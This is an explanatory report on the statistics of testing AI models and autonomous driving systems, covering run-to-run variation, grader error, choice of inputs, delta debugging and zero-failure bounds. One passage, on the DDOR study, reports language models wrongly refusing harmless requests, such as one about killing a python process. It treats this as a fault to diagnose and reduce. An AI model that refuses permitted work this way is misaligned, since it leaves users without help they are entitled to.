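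Simulated driving tests can give different results on different runs, even though the tester controls the whole environment. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin reran scenarios in two widely used simulators without changing the scenarios or the driving software. Results varied between runs in 43.6% of the benchmark scenarios in CARLA, but in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios in MetaDrive. In CARLA, the requirement to avoid hitting other vehicles was among the most affected. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because CARLA ran a more complex driving system through scenarios built around dangerous events. Still, a tester who ran each CARLA scenario only once would have recorded many results that another run could reverse.

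Some simulators add randomness on purpose, for example to imitate unpredictable drivers, and a fixed seed makes that randomness repeatable. Unintended variation is harder to control. It can come from the game engine the simulator runs on, which performs many operations in parallel and in no guaranteed order.

Timing can have the same effect inside the driving software. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In one scenario, the simulated car cut off another vehicle and hit it in 4 of 20 runs. Apollo's planning module, which decides where the car should go, always produces the same plan from the same input, but messages from the other modules reach it at slightly different moments, so its input varies. At that failure rate, a tester who saw the scenario fail once and then repeated it three times would see three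 passes 51% of the time.

Huai and colleagues examined 6,158 scenarios and found that collisions appeared or disappeared between runs in 187 of them, or 3%. This is far below the CARLA figure, but Osikowicz and colleagues counted breaches of eleven requirements, not only collisions. Such percentages also depend on the number of reruns, because each rerun gives a scenario another chance to change its result.

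Testers on a track can't set a car's speed or time a dummy's release exactly, so they accept any run within stated tolerances. Suppose a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about 40 centimetres more to stop from 41 km/h than from 40 km/h, and if the dummy appears a tenth of a second late, the car has another 1.1 metres less room to stop. If the car only just stops in time, the repeats may measure the precision of the equipment as much as the quality of the software.

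### When the grader is wrong

Someone or something must also decide whether each run passed. For language models this is often another model, and even a good judge produces false alarms in a long test. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, and the system under test gives 150 safe answers. The chance of at least one false "failure" is

1 − 0.995^150 = 0.53, or 53%.

If a tester repeats a prompt that the judge wrongly flagged, the repeats will probably pass, and the record will look like a rare random failure even though the system never failed. False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If a system fails once in a thousand runs, and the judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags about five runs in a thousand, only about one flag in six will be genuine.

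Larsen isolated one part of this error by looking at prompts that had produced exactly the same text on all five runs at temperature zero. Any difference between the labels for one of these prompts had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts answered by a Llama model, but for 9 of 154 answered by a Qwen model. A judge with a low error rate on one system's answers may therefore have a higher one on another's. This check misses any error that the judge makes every time.

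The definition of failure can matter more than the judge's slips. Broadwater's judge counted any response to a harmful request as a failure unless it contained an explicit refusal, even if it gave no dangerous help. The results at temperature zero show how much depends on such choices:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Also answers without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
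| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma failed more often than GPT-OSS under every definition of failure, but the ratio between their failure rates ranged from 2.5 to 11 depending on the definition. Repeating the test more times would not settle which ratio to report.

When human graders disagree, collecting more ratings per item can reduce the error. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated different ways of splitting a rating budget between items and raters, using real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar material. They concluded that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Rating more items works better for measuring agreement with the majority verdict, while capturing the range of opinion takes more raters per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable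 Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item were not enough for many common measures.

Korn and Welty worked on both studies, so the studies do not independently confirm each other. Both studies also deal with statistical comparisons, often on questions where reasonable people differ. A clear outcome, such as whether a car hit a dummy, does not need ten raters, but a single rating of a borderline refusal is a weak basis for calling the run a failure.

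### Repeats that agree for the wrong reason

Eight identical results may contain no more information than one. If a tester reuses one seed on a server whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, every run must match the first. The results will also match if the software stores the first answer and returns it seven more times. In either case, the tester has observed only one draw, so the lower bound of 0.69 on the failure rate after eight straight failures does not apply.

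An unnoticed condition can have a similar effect. In one test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching never changed the gap between a model's top two scores at any batch size when the text was 512 tokens long. When the text was 384 tokens long, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap at more than half of the steps, but batches of 32 never did. A tester who used only 512-token texts would conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable.

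Suppose a test fails on 95% of runs while a server is busy and never at other times, and the server is busy half the time. The long-run failure probability is 47.5%. If the tester does all eight runs in one randomly chosen hour, there is a 33% chance that all eight fail, and the bound of 0.69 will then be wrong. If the tester does each run in a separately chosen hour, that chance falls to about 0.3%. The formula assumes that runs are independent, and only the second plan comes close to meeting that assumption.

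Repeating a test exactly helps an engineer find and repair a fault. Huai and colleagues reliably reproduced faulty decisions by recording the messages that reached the planning module and replaying them. However, this does not measure how often the fault will occur on the road.

### How to check the repeats

For each run, testers should log the seed, the temperature, the exact model and software versions, the time and, for agents, whatever the tools and web pages returned. If the failures cluster on one day or one version, the runs don't share a single failure probability, and testers should not pool them in one binomial calculation. If long answers generated at a high temperature match word for word, the runs may have shared a seed or returned a stored answer.

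Spreading the runs over several hours and days makes a temporary condition less likely to affect all of them, but it also gives the provider time to update the model, and a run on a new version is no longer a repeat. To find out whether a condition such as batching matters, testers should first run the test twice without changing it, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did. Otherwise they may blame the condition for variation that was there anyway.

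Someone who does not know the original verdicts should then regrade some of the answers. In one of Kadadekar's studies, the judge saw only the prompt and the response, so it could not favour one batch condition over another. The sample also needs to be large enough to catch rare mistakes. Broadwater manually reviewed 100 randomly chosen outputs, but if a judge misgrades 0.5% of answers, a sample of that size will contain no misgraded answers 61% of the time. When failures are few, it is better to regrade all of them and a random sample of the passes. Regrading only the failures would correct false alarms but leave every missed failure in place, so the corrected failure rate could only go down.

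## Varying the test to find how far a failure extends

Repeating a test measures p(x) for only one input. To find out whether a failure like the one in Austin extends to other streets or conditions, testers have to change the input. Each run on a new input leaves one fewer run for repeating an old one, so testers must decide how to divide their runs.

### Variation between inputs and within them

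A model with two steps describes the problem. First, draw an input x at random from the stated use, so that common inputs come up more often than rare ones. Then run the system on x, where it fails with probability p(x). Score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. The average score over many such draws is P, the overall failure rate, and the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from P) is P(1 − P). This total has two parts:

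P(1 − P) = Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)

Var(p) measures how much the failure probability differs between inputs. The other part measures how much results vary by chance between runs on the same input, averaged over the inputs. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total that comes from differences between inputs:

ρ = Var(p) / (P(1 − P))

ρ is 0 when every input has the same failure probability, as in system A from the start of this report, and 1 when every input either always fails or always passes, as in system B. Both systems fail on 10% of runs, so their total variance is 0.09. System C has the same total variance, but it fails 30% of the time on the third of its inputs that contain a negation and never on the others. Its Var(p) is 0.3²/3 − 0.1² = 0.02, so its ρ is 0.02/0.09, or about 0.22.

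We can also estimate ρ from reruns. When a run on a randomly drawn input fails, the chance that a repeat on the same input also fails is P + ρ(1 − P). For system C this is 0.1 + 0.22 × 0.9, or about 30%.

### Dividing forty runs

Suppose a system has an overall failure rate of 0.2 and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, and its testers can afford 40 runs. They draw n inputs at random, run each one r times and use the share of failures as their estimate of P. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is

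√( P(1 − P)/n × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/r) ).

| Design | Standard error of the estimate of P |
|---|---|
| 1 input, run 40 times | 0.29 |
| 8 inputs, run 5 times each | 0.11 |
| 20 inputs, run twice each | 0.08 |
| 40 inputs, run once each | 0.06 |

With a single input, even a million repeats would leave the standard error at 0.28, because the testers would know p(x) almost perfectly for that input but nothing about any other. Treating the 40 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.06 for every design, which is right only for the last. For eight inputs run five times each, the true variance is 1 + (r − 1)ρ = 3 times the variance calculated that way. Statisticians call this multiple the design effect.

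Running 40 inputs once each gives the best estimate of P but no information about ρ. As with systems A and B, the number of failures in single runs follows the same distribution whatever ρ is, so testers need a second run on the same input. If they run 20 inputs twice each, they should expect about six inputs with one pass and one failure when ρ is 0, about three when ρ is 0.5 and none when ρ is 1.

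Another plan is to run 33 inputs once and then rerun the ones that failed, probably six or seven of them. If ρ is 0.5, about 60% of the reruns will fail too, compared with 20% if ρ is 0. The standard error of P rises only to 0.07. The testers must leave the reruns out of the estimate of P, because they rerun only failures.

New inputs often cost more than repeats. A different street for the Austin test would have needed another site and another place to park the bus, while another approach to the same bus took a few minutes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the number of repeats that makes the estimate as precise as possible for the money:

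r = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new input / cost of a run ).

When ρ is 0.5 and a new input costs as much as 25 runs, the best plan is five runs per input.

### What repeats add on real tests

Zhou and colleagues also measured the intraclass correlation directly. They gave 16 language models 99 recent programming problems, ran each problem five times under each of two prompts, and had an automatic judge check the programs. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval for performance on new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

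Zhou and colleagues still recommend two or three runs per problem, because one run cannot separate variation between runs from variation between problems. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent made their intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, they could not reliably separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard. Their figures come from one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would normally add variation between runs.

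Chance plays a larger part on other tests. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, found more variation between runs than between scenarios on all nine of its measures. The scenario explained 27% to 31% of the variation in whether an agent completed its task, and almost none of the variation in some other measures. Testers therefore need to estimate ρ from a small trial of their own, with at least two runs per input, rather than borrow a value from someone else's test.

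The correlation also determines how many runs it takes to learn which inputs are the hard ones. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to compare different configurations of an agent, and the same formula works for inputs. If testers average n runs on each input, the share of the variation in those averages that reflects real differences is

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common standard, takes four runs per input when ρ is 0.5 and ten when ρ is 0.3. A ranking of inputs from single runs is mostly noise when ρ is low.

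Testers can also run reworded versions of the inputs they already have. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. The best plan added new questions until none were left and then added new wordings, which roughly halved the error. A plan that used each question once stopped improving when the questions ran out, and one that ran every question three times used two-thirds of its budget on repeats.

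### Clark's warning about chosen items

Herbert Clark warned psychologists about this problem in 1973. In what is known as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", a researcher tests a few words and draws a conclusion about all words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his example. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random and finds that people do better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds that people do better on the verbs. Both results are statistically significant, though people do equally well on nouns and verbs as a whole. Each experimenter has found a real difference between two short lists and mistaken it for a difference between nouns and verbs in general.

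Adding participants would make this worse, because the accidental difference between the lists would look more certain. Repeating a few chosen prompts has the same effect. Forster and Dickinson used simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* to show that a test that ignores differences between items can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. At the usual 5% level, at least half of all experiments with no real effect would then give a false positive.

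*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that most brain-imaging researchers would question a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many still compare five pictures or sounds with five others. Running ten hand-written prompts a hundred times each accurately measures how an AI system handles those ten prompts. But if the developer wants to make a claim about medical questions or school buses in general, the relevant sample size is closer to ten than to a thousand.

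Random sampling would solve the problem, but testers can rarely list every input a system will meet. They can at least say which kinds of input they meant to cover and how they chose the examples. They should also choose the variants before seeing any results. Otherwise they can easily keep writing variants until several fail and then describe those as typical.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from a team at Google, varies both the runs and the inputs. It tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of prompts, each with an original and three variants that change names, clause order or visual details. The correct answer may differ between variants, but the skill and the logic of the task stay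 the same. Each model answered all 544 prompts six times.

The main measure is the chance that a model gets 16 runs in a row right, four on each prompt in a family. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, managed this 92.4% of the time. If the failures fell evenly over all runs, the figures would be much lower:

| Model | Single runs correct | All 16 runs correct | All 16 correct if failures fell evenly |
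|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last two columns differ because failures cluster. Much of this clustering occurs on individual prompts, and models with similar scores differ in how much their failures cluster. The published results imply that when one of Astra's runs failed, the chance that three more runs on the same prompt would all fail was over 90%. For GPT-6.2 Sol, which had almost the same accuracy, it was about 60%. Astra behaves more like system B, although its figure depends on only about a dozen prompts.

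Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall from a perfect score to prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half to prompts that it failed in only some runs. This split describes the results of six runs, not the underlying probabilities. Zero passes in six runs is still compatible with a pass rate of up to 39%, by the same calculation that gave the bounds for Austin. A model that fails a prompt 80% of the time has a 26% chance of failing it in all six runs. With more runs, some prompts would move from the "consistent" half to the other half, but none could move in the opposite direction.

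For the twelve best models, a failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failures on the other three in its family, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. The correlation should be stronger if a model fails because it lacks a skill. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four runs of a prompt right 93.8% of the time. If the four prompts in a family were independent, it would get all 16 runs right 0.938^4 = 77.4% of the time, and it actually did so 80.5% of the time. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models failed at all, its failures were all on one prompt.

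Different models often failed the same prompt, so these isolated failures were not simply bad luck. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 failures in 108 runs, compared with 11 in 324 runs for the other three prompts. Reviewers had checked that family for ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. Something in that variant caused most of the models to fail, even though they could solve three tasks that looked equivalent to a person.

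More reasoning before answering reduced some failures much more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort instead of low, its rate of 16 correct runs rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Extra reasoning seems to help a model correct slips in a procedure, but it helps little when the model has misread the picture. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to label all the wrong answers, and it labeled about 73% as involving a mistake in visual perception.

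The team kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four runs, and it applied a similar rule to the variants. Failure rates on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence about P in everyday use. The rule also admits prompts that models rarely fail. A prompt that each model had a 5% chance of failing on each run would still have had a 64% chance of passing this filter, because it was run 20 times in total.

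Selection may also have lowered the correlation within families. The benchmark contains no families that every model finds easy, so its families differ less from one another than those in an ordinary mixture of tasks would. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the team did not choose the prompts for those models' mistakes. The low correlation is good evidence that a failure on one prompt in this benchmark does little to predict failure on the near-identical prompts in the same family, but it is not an estimate for AI systems in general.

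### When the same mistake returns

Links between related inputs were much stronger in the mortgage test by Toles and colleagues. It has 47 questions of the kind loan officers ask, each with four sets of documents. Two sets call for one answer and two call for the other, so each set can be paired with another that calls for the same answer. The study's error ratios ran from 3.0 to 10.7, and the percentages behind them allow a comparison with Google's families.

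| Model | Wrong on the twin after an error | Wrong on the twin after a correct answer | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 10.9% | 5.6 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 | 0.58 |

For twins with the same error rate, the correlation is the difference between the two percentages. It ranges from 0.50 to 0.73 across the seven models, far above the 0.09 to 0.20 in Google's families. It also compares models more fairly than the ratio does. Mistral has the lowest ratio, but its ratio couldn't exceed 3.5 because it errs on 28.6% of twins even after a correct answer. By correlation, its errors cluster more than DeepSeek's.

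The difference in tasks probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Toles and colleagues examined Gemini's 36 wrong answers to questions that asked for a list of transactions. Eight came from gaps in domain knowledge, such as the belief that every wire transfer is international, and 12 came from miscategorizing a transaction. That false belief affects any set of documents that includes a wire transfer, whereas a miscount of overlapping objects depends on how the objects lie in one picture, and a variant may arrange them differently.

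The design of the mortgage study also raises the correlation. Both twins have the same correct answer, so a model that tends to answer "yes" will be wrong on both documents whenever the right answer is "no". That failure is also systematic, but it may have nothing to do with mortgages. Toles and colleagues also took their questions from real users without requiring that a model fail them first, so easy questions stayed in the set and increased the differences between questions.

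### How a failure can stop at one prompt

A model can fail one prompt almost every time and pass a near-copy almost every time, so neither result looks random when a tester repeats the prompt. This can happen because a small change to the prompt can shift the scores the model uses to choose each token. Suppose an answer depends on one token, and on the original prompt the wrong token scores 3 points higher than the right one. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the wrong token about 95% of the time. If the change shifts the gap by 6 points in favor of the right token, that token leads by 3 and the failure rate drops to about 5%.

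At a lower temperature of 0.5, the same two prompts would fail 99.8% and 0.2% of the time. Lowering the temperature reduces variation between runs without changing the point at which one answer becomes more likely than the other. This is a simplification, because real answers involve many tokens and intermediate steps, but it explains why a model can fail consistently on one input even when the failure extends to very few others.

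A driving system can have similar thresholds. If its software brakes only above a certain confidence that an object is a pedestrian, a dummy that scores just below that level may cause a collision on every run, while one in a brighter coat would cause none.

A report of a failure should say how often it occurred on the original input and how often on variations of it. "Failed 6 of 6 runs on the original prompt and 1 of 18 runs on three rewordings" describes a narrow but stable fault. "Failed 2 of 6 runs on the original and 7 of 18 on the rewordings" describes a wide but intermittent one, which would probably affect more users. A tester who repeated only the original prompt would rank the first fault as worse.

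### Changing one factor

Once testers know that some inputs fail and others pass, they can look for the condition that causes the failure. The simplest method is to change one thing and compare the results. Suppose a prompt fails in all five new runs, and a version without its negation fails in none out of five. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if removing the negation had no effect.

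If the negation is irrelevant, the five failures are equally likely to fall on any five of the ten runs. There are 252 possible sets of five runs, and only one puts every failure on the original prompt, so the one-sided probability is 1/252, or 0.4%. With three runs of each version there are only 20 possible sets, so the probability of three failures against none is 1/20, or 5%.

| Failures on the original | Failures on the changed version | One-sided probability |
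|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5% |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 10% |

"One-sided" means the testers predicted beforehand that the change would reduce failures. If they would have cared equally about an increase, the probabilities double. The failure that prompted the comparison does not count, for the same reason it does not count towards the bound on p(x).

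The order of the runs also matters. If the testers run the original five times in the morning and the changed version five times in the afternoon, a busier server or a change in the light could explain the result. They should run the two versions in a random order, so that changing conditions don't systematically favor either version and the calculation remains valid.

One run of each version is not enough, although many studies of prompt wording have relied on it. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a single output may be far from typical for its prompt. A researcher who compares single outputs will attribute ordinary variation between runs to the wording and may overestimate the wording's effect. Treating one run as typical of an input is similar to the mistake Clark described, which is treating a few inputs as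 typical of a population.

Small comparisons also miss small effects. Ball and colleagues asked an older model, GPT-4, how many times "mango" appeared in a list of ten items. When they moved the list to the start of the question, correct answers rose from 445 in 500 to 483 in 500. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but a tester who ran each version five times would have a 47% probability of seeing no failures. With five runs of each version, a tester can identify a condition that turns failure on or off but can't rule out one that doubles or triples a low failure rate.

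### A change of name

In the mortgage study, Toles and colleagues inserted a deposit into a bank statement, varied only the sender's name, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which deposits could be of foreign origin. The model never listed the deposit with ten English personal names, but listed it every time with ten Arabic, ten Hindi and ten Chinese names in their own scripts. If the language made no difference, the probability of ten against none would be one in 184,756 for each language compared with English.

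Each group contained ten different names, so the result does not depend on one unusual name. Ten repeats with a single name could have reached the same probability but would have shown nothing about the other nine. Three other models also flagged all 30 names in these scripts, though two of them flagged some English names too.

A name in Arabic script differs from an English one in both language and alphabet. Toles and colleagues separated the two by writing the same names in Latin letters. Gemini then listed none of the ten Arabic names and none of the ten Hindi names, but still listed seven of the ten Chinese names. The script was apparently the trigger for Arabic and Hindi personal names, but the trigger for Chinese names was at least partly something else.

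The pattern changed again with company names. Gemini listed nine of ten Arabic company names in Latin letters, but one of ten Hindi ones. A developer who had tested only personal names might have converted all names to Latin script and declared the problem solved. The effect of a change can depend on the rest of the input, so testers need to try it on several inputs before they generalize about the trigger.

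GPT-4's counting errors varied in the same way. When "mango" made up about 70% of the list instead of half, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 70.2% on lists of ten items but rose from 12.4% to 19.0% on lists of 30. Ball and colleagues conclude that we can't rely on intuition about people to tell which changes should make no difference to a language model.

To test a general claim, such as "negation causes the failure", testers can write several unrelated questions, each with and without a negation, and run every version once. Suppose that in five pairs the negated version fails and the plain version passes. If negation made no difference, each of those pairs was equally likely to go the other way, so the probability that the negated version would be the one to fail in all five is 1/32, or 3.1%. This is weaker evidence than the 1/252 from repeating one pair five times, but it supports a claim about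 negation, not just about one question.

### Trying many factors

Testers seldom know which factor to change, so they try several. Suppose a prompt fails on 70% of runs and happens to fail all three baseline runs. The testers then make 20 changes, none of which has any effect, and run each version three times. Each version has a 2.7% chance of passing all three runs. There is a 42% chance that at least one version does, and the testers would then probably announce that they had found the trigger.

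One remedy is a stricter threshold. With 20 factors, the usual correction divides 5% by 20, which gives 0.25%. Five failures against none does not meet that threshold, but six against none does, with a p-value of 1/924. It often takes less testing to treat the first round as a search, then retest the most promising factor with new runs of both versions and leave the first-round runs out of the final count. Another good check is to add the suspected trigger to inputs that normally pass, because a real trigger should make at least some of them fail.

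Testers can sometimes spot a possible factor in the failures they already have, as when most of a model's errors on one arithmetic problem involved the same fraction. They still need to compare new inputs with and without that factor, since almost any group of failures will have something in common.

### Removing parts until the failure disappears

*Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) describes delta debugging, an automated method for shortening an input while keeping the failure. In the paper's example, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions. Delta debugging reduced these to three actions that still caused the crash, and reduced a web page of 896 lines to the one line responsible.

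*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes a method for shrinking an input that makes a system fail. The method splits the input into parts and runs the system on each part alone and on the input without that part. If one of these smaller inputs still causes the failure, the method continues with that one. If none does, it divides the input more finely and tries again. It stops when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. A shorter failing input may still exist, because the method does not try every combination. The paper recommends running the method automatically whenever a test fails.

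Delta debugging in this form assumes that one run is enough to show whether a shorter input still fails. If the failure occurs on 70% of runs, a single run will wrongly reject a good reduction 30% of the time. The testers could run each candidate three times and accept it if any run fails, which lowers that error to 2.7%. But they would then have a 27% chance of accepting a fragment that is unrelated to the original problem and fails on 10% of runs.

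*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method to simulated lifts and robots whose results vary between runs. Repeating every candidate many times would take too long, since one lift test can cover a whole day with thousands of passengers. The paper's faster versions accept reductions provisionally, check them with repeated runs only when necessary and go back if a check fails. They also compare the kind of failure, so that a different fault is not mistaken for the original.

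The shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues explain that the removed parts had added variation. A test with a higher p(x) is useful for repairs because engineers need fewer runs to see whether a fix has worked. But it no longer measures how often the failure occurs in use, where the removed parts are still present.

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied delta debugging to language models that refuse harmless requests. In one example, a model refused to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" The method isolated the word "kill". When the researchers replaced it with "terminate", the model answered.

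Replacing the word is better evidence than reducing the question to that word. A model may have good reason to be wary of "kill" on its own, so it may refuse the bare word and the full question for different reasons. Replacing the word inside the full question keeps the rest of the request intact. If the model refuses only some of the time, a single successful replacement could still be luck, but the wider results make that less likely. Across six models, rewriting the isolated fragments reduced wrongful refusals on existing benchmarks by an average of 69%. In the remaining cases, the fragment may have been only part of the trigger, or the new wording may have contained another one.

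## What a test with no failures, or very few, can show

When engineers believe they have fixed a failure, they rerun the test. If every run passes, the result sets an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is high when there are few runs. For example, a system that still fails on a third of its runs would pass five in a row 13% of the time.

### The rule of three

If every run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

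(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the Austin calculation with passes and failures exchanged. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well from about 30 runs upwards and overstates the bound for fewer.

| Runs without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
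| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The formula also gives the number of runs needed to catch a failure of a given frequency. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a tester needs 299 runs if its probability is 1% per run, and 2,995 if its probability is 0.1%.

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets a 1% requirement, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. Testers can allow a few failures if they plan more runs. At most one failure in 473 runs, or at most two in 628, also supports the claim that the rate is below 1%. The 628-run plan raises that system's chance of passing to 39%. For large n, the upper bound is about 4.7/n after one failure in n runs and 6.3/n after two.

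Testers have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. If the true failure rate is 1%, a developer who starts again from zero after each failure has roughly even odds of getting 299 runs in a row without a failure within 14 attempts.

The count should start again if the developer has changed the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, add that a repair can introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one. In their view, the only way to gain confidence that the repair has not done so is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

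The bound applies to p(x) if all the runs repeat one input, and to the overall failure rate P if each run uses a new input drawn at random from the stated use. Tests that repeat each of several inputs fall between these two cases. Suppose a tester runs 30 random prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If every prompt either always fails or always passes, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results about P, and the bound is 9.5% rather than the 1% that 300 independent results would give.

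### Systems that must almost never fail

Some systems need failure rates far below any in the table. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

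The obstacle is smaller for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, could reach the same standard in 16 days. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at its normal speed saves no time. Testers must also decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than the run.

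Language models are easier to test in bulk, because a developer can run many copies in parallel, but people also use them in bulk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* puts the use of deployed models at billions of queries a day. After 3,000 runs on randomly drawn queries without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, which still allows a million failures in every billion queries.

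Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli with Bayesian statistics. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of another thousand without one. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would take a billion hours of testing. The rule of succession gives nearly the same answer for a series of separate runs.

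A strong prior belief helps, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, an observer who first expects a median of a million hours before the first failure will expect a median of 1,001,000 after a thousand hours without a failure.

Engineers have tried to get around these limits by building several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail independently once in a million executions, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that the versions may not fail independently, and that testing for such rare joint failures is as hard as testing the whole system. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.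 Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of this to inputs that are hard for every version. Similarly, 15 of the 18 models in Google's benchmark failed the same spatial puzzle.

Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns because the frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

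Statistical testing can still support a moderate claim, such as the claim of one failure in a thousand demands for Sizewell B. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at safety integrity level 4, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015,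 less than 0.5% of the distance needed.

A larger fleet would cover the same distance in less time. Two thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day at the same speed, would finish in about 18 months. But a company with that many cars on the road is probably already carrying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what test-driving could show before the public used the cars.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance, it would need to be about 13 times as safe. The required distance is shorter if weaker evidence is acceptable. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

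Once deaths occur, comparing the death rates of self-driving cars and human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to give an 80% chance of detecting, again with 95% confidence, that they are 20% safer than human drivers.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event, to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
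|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

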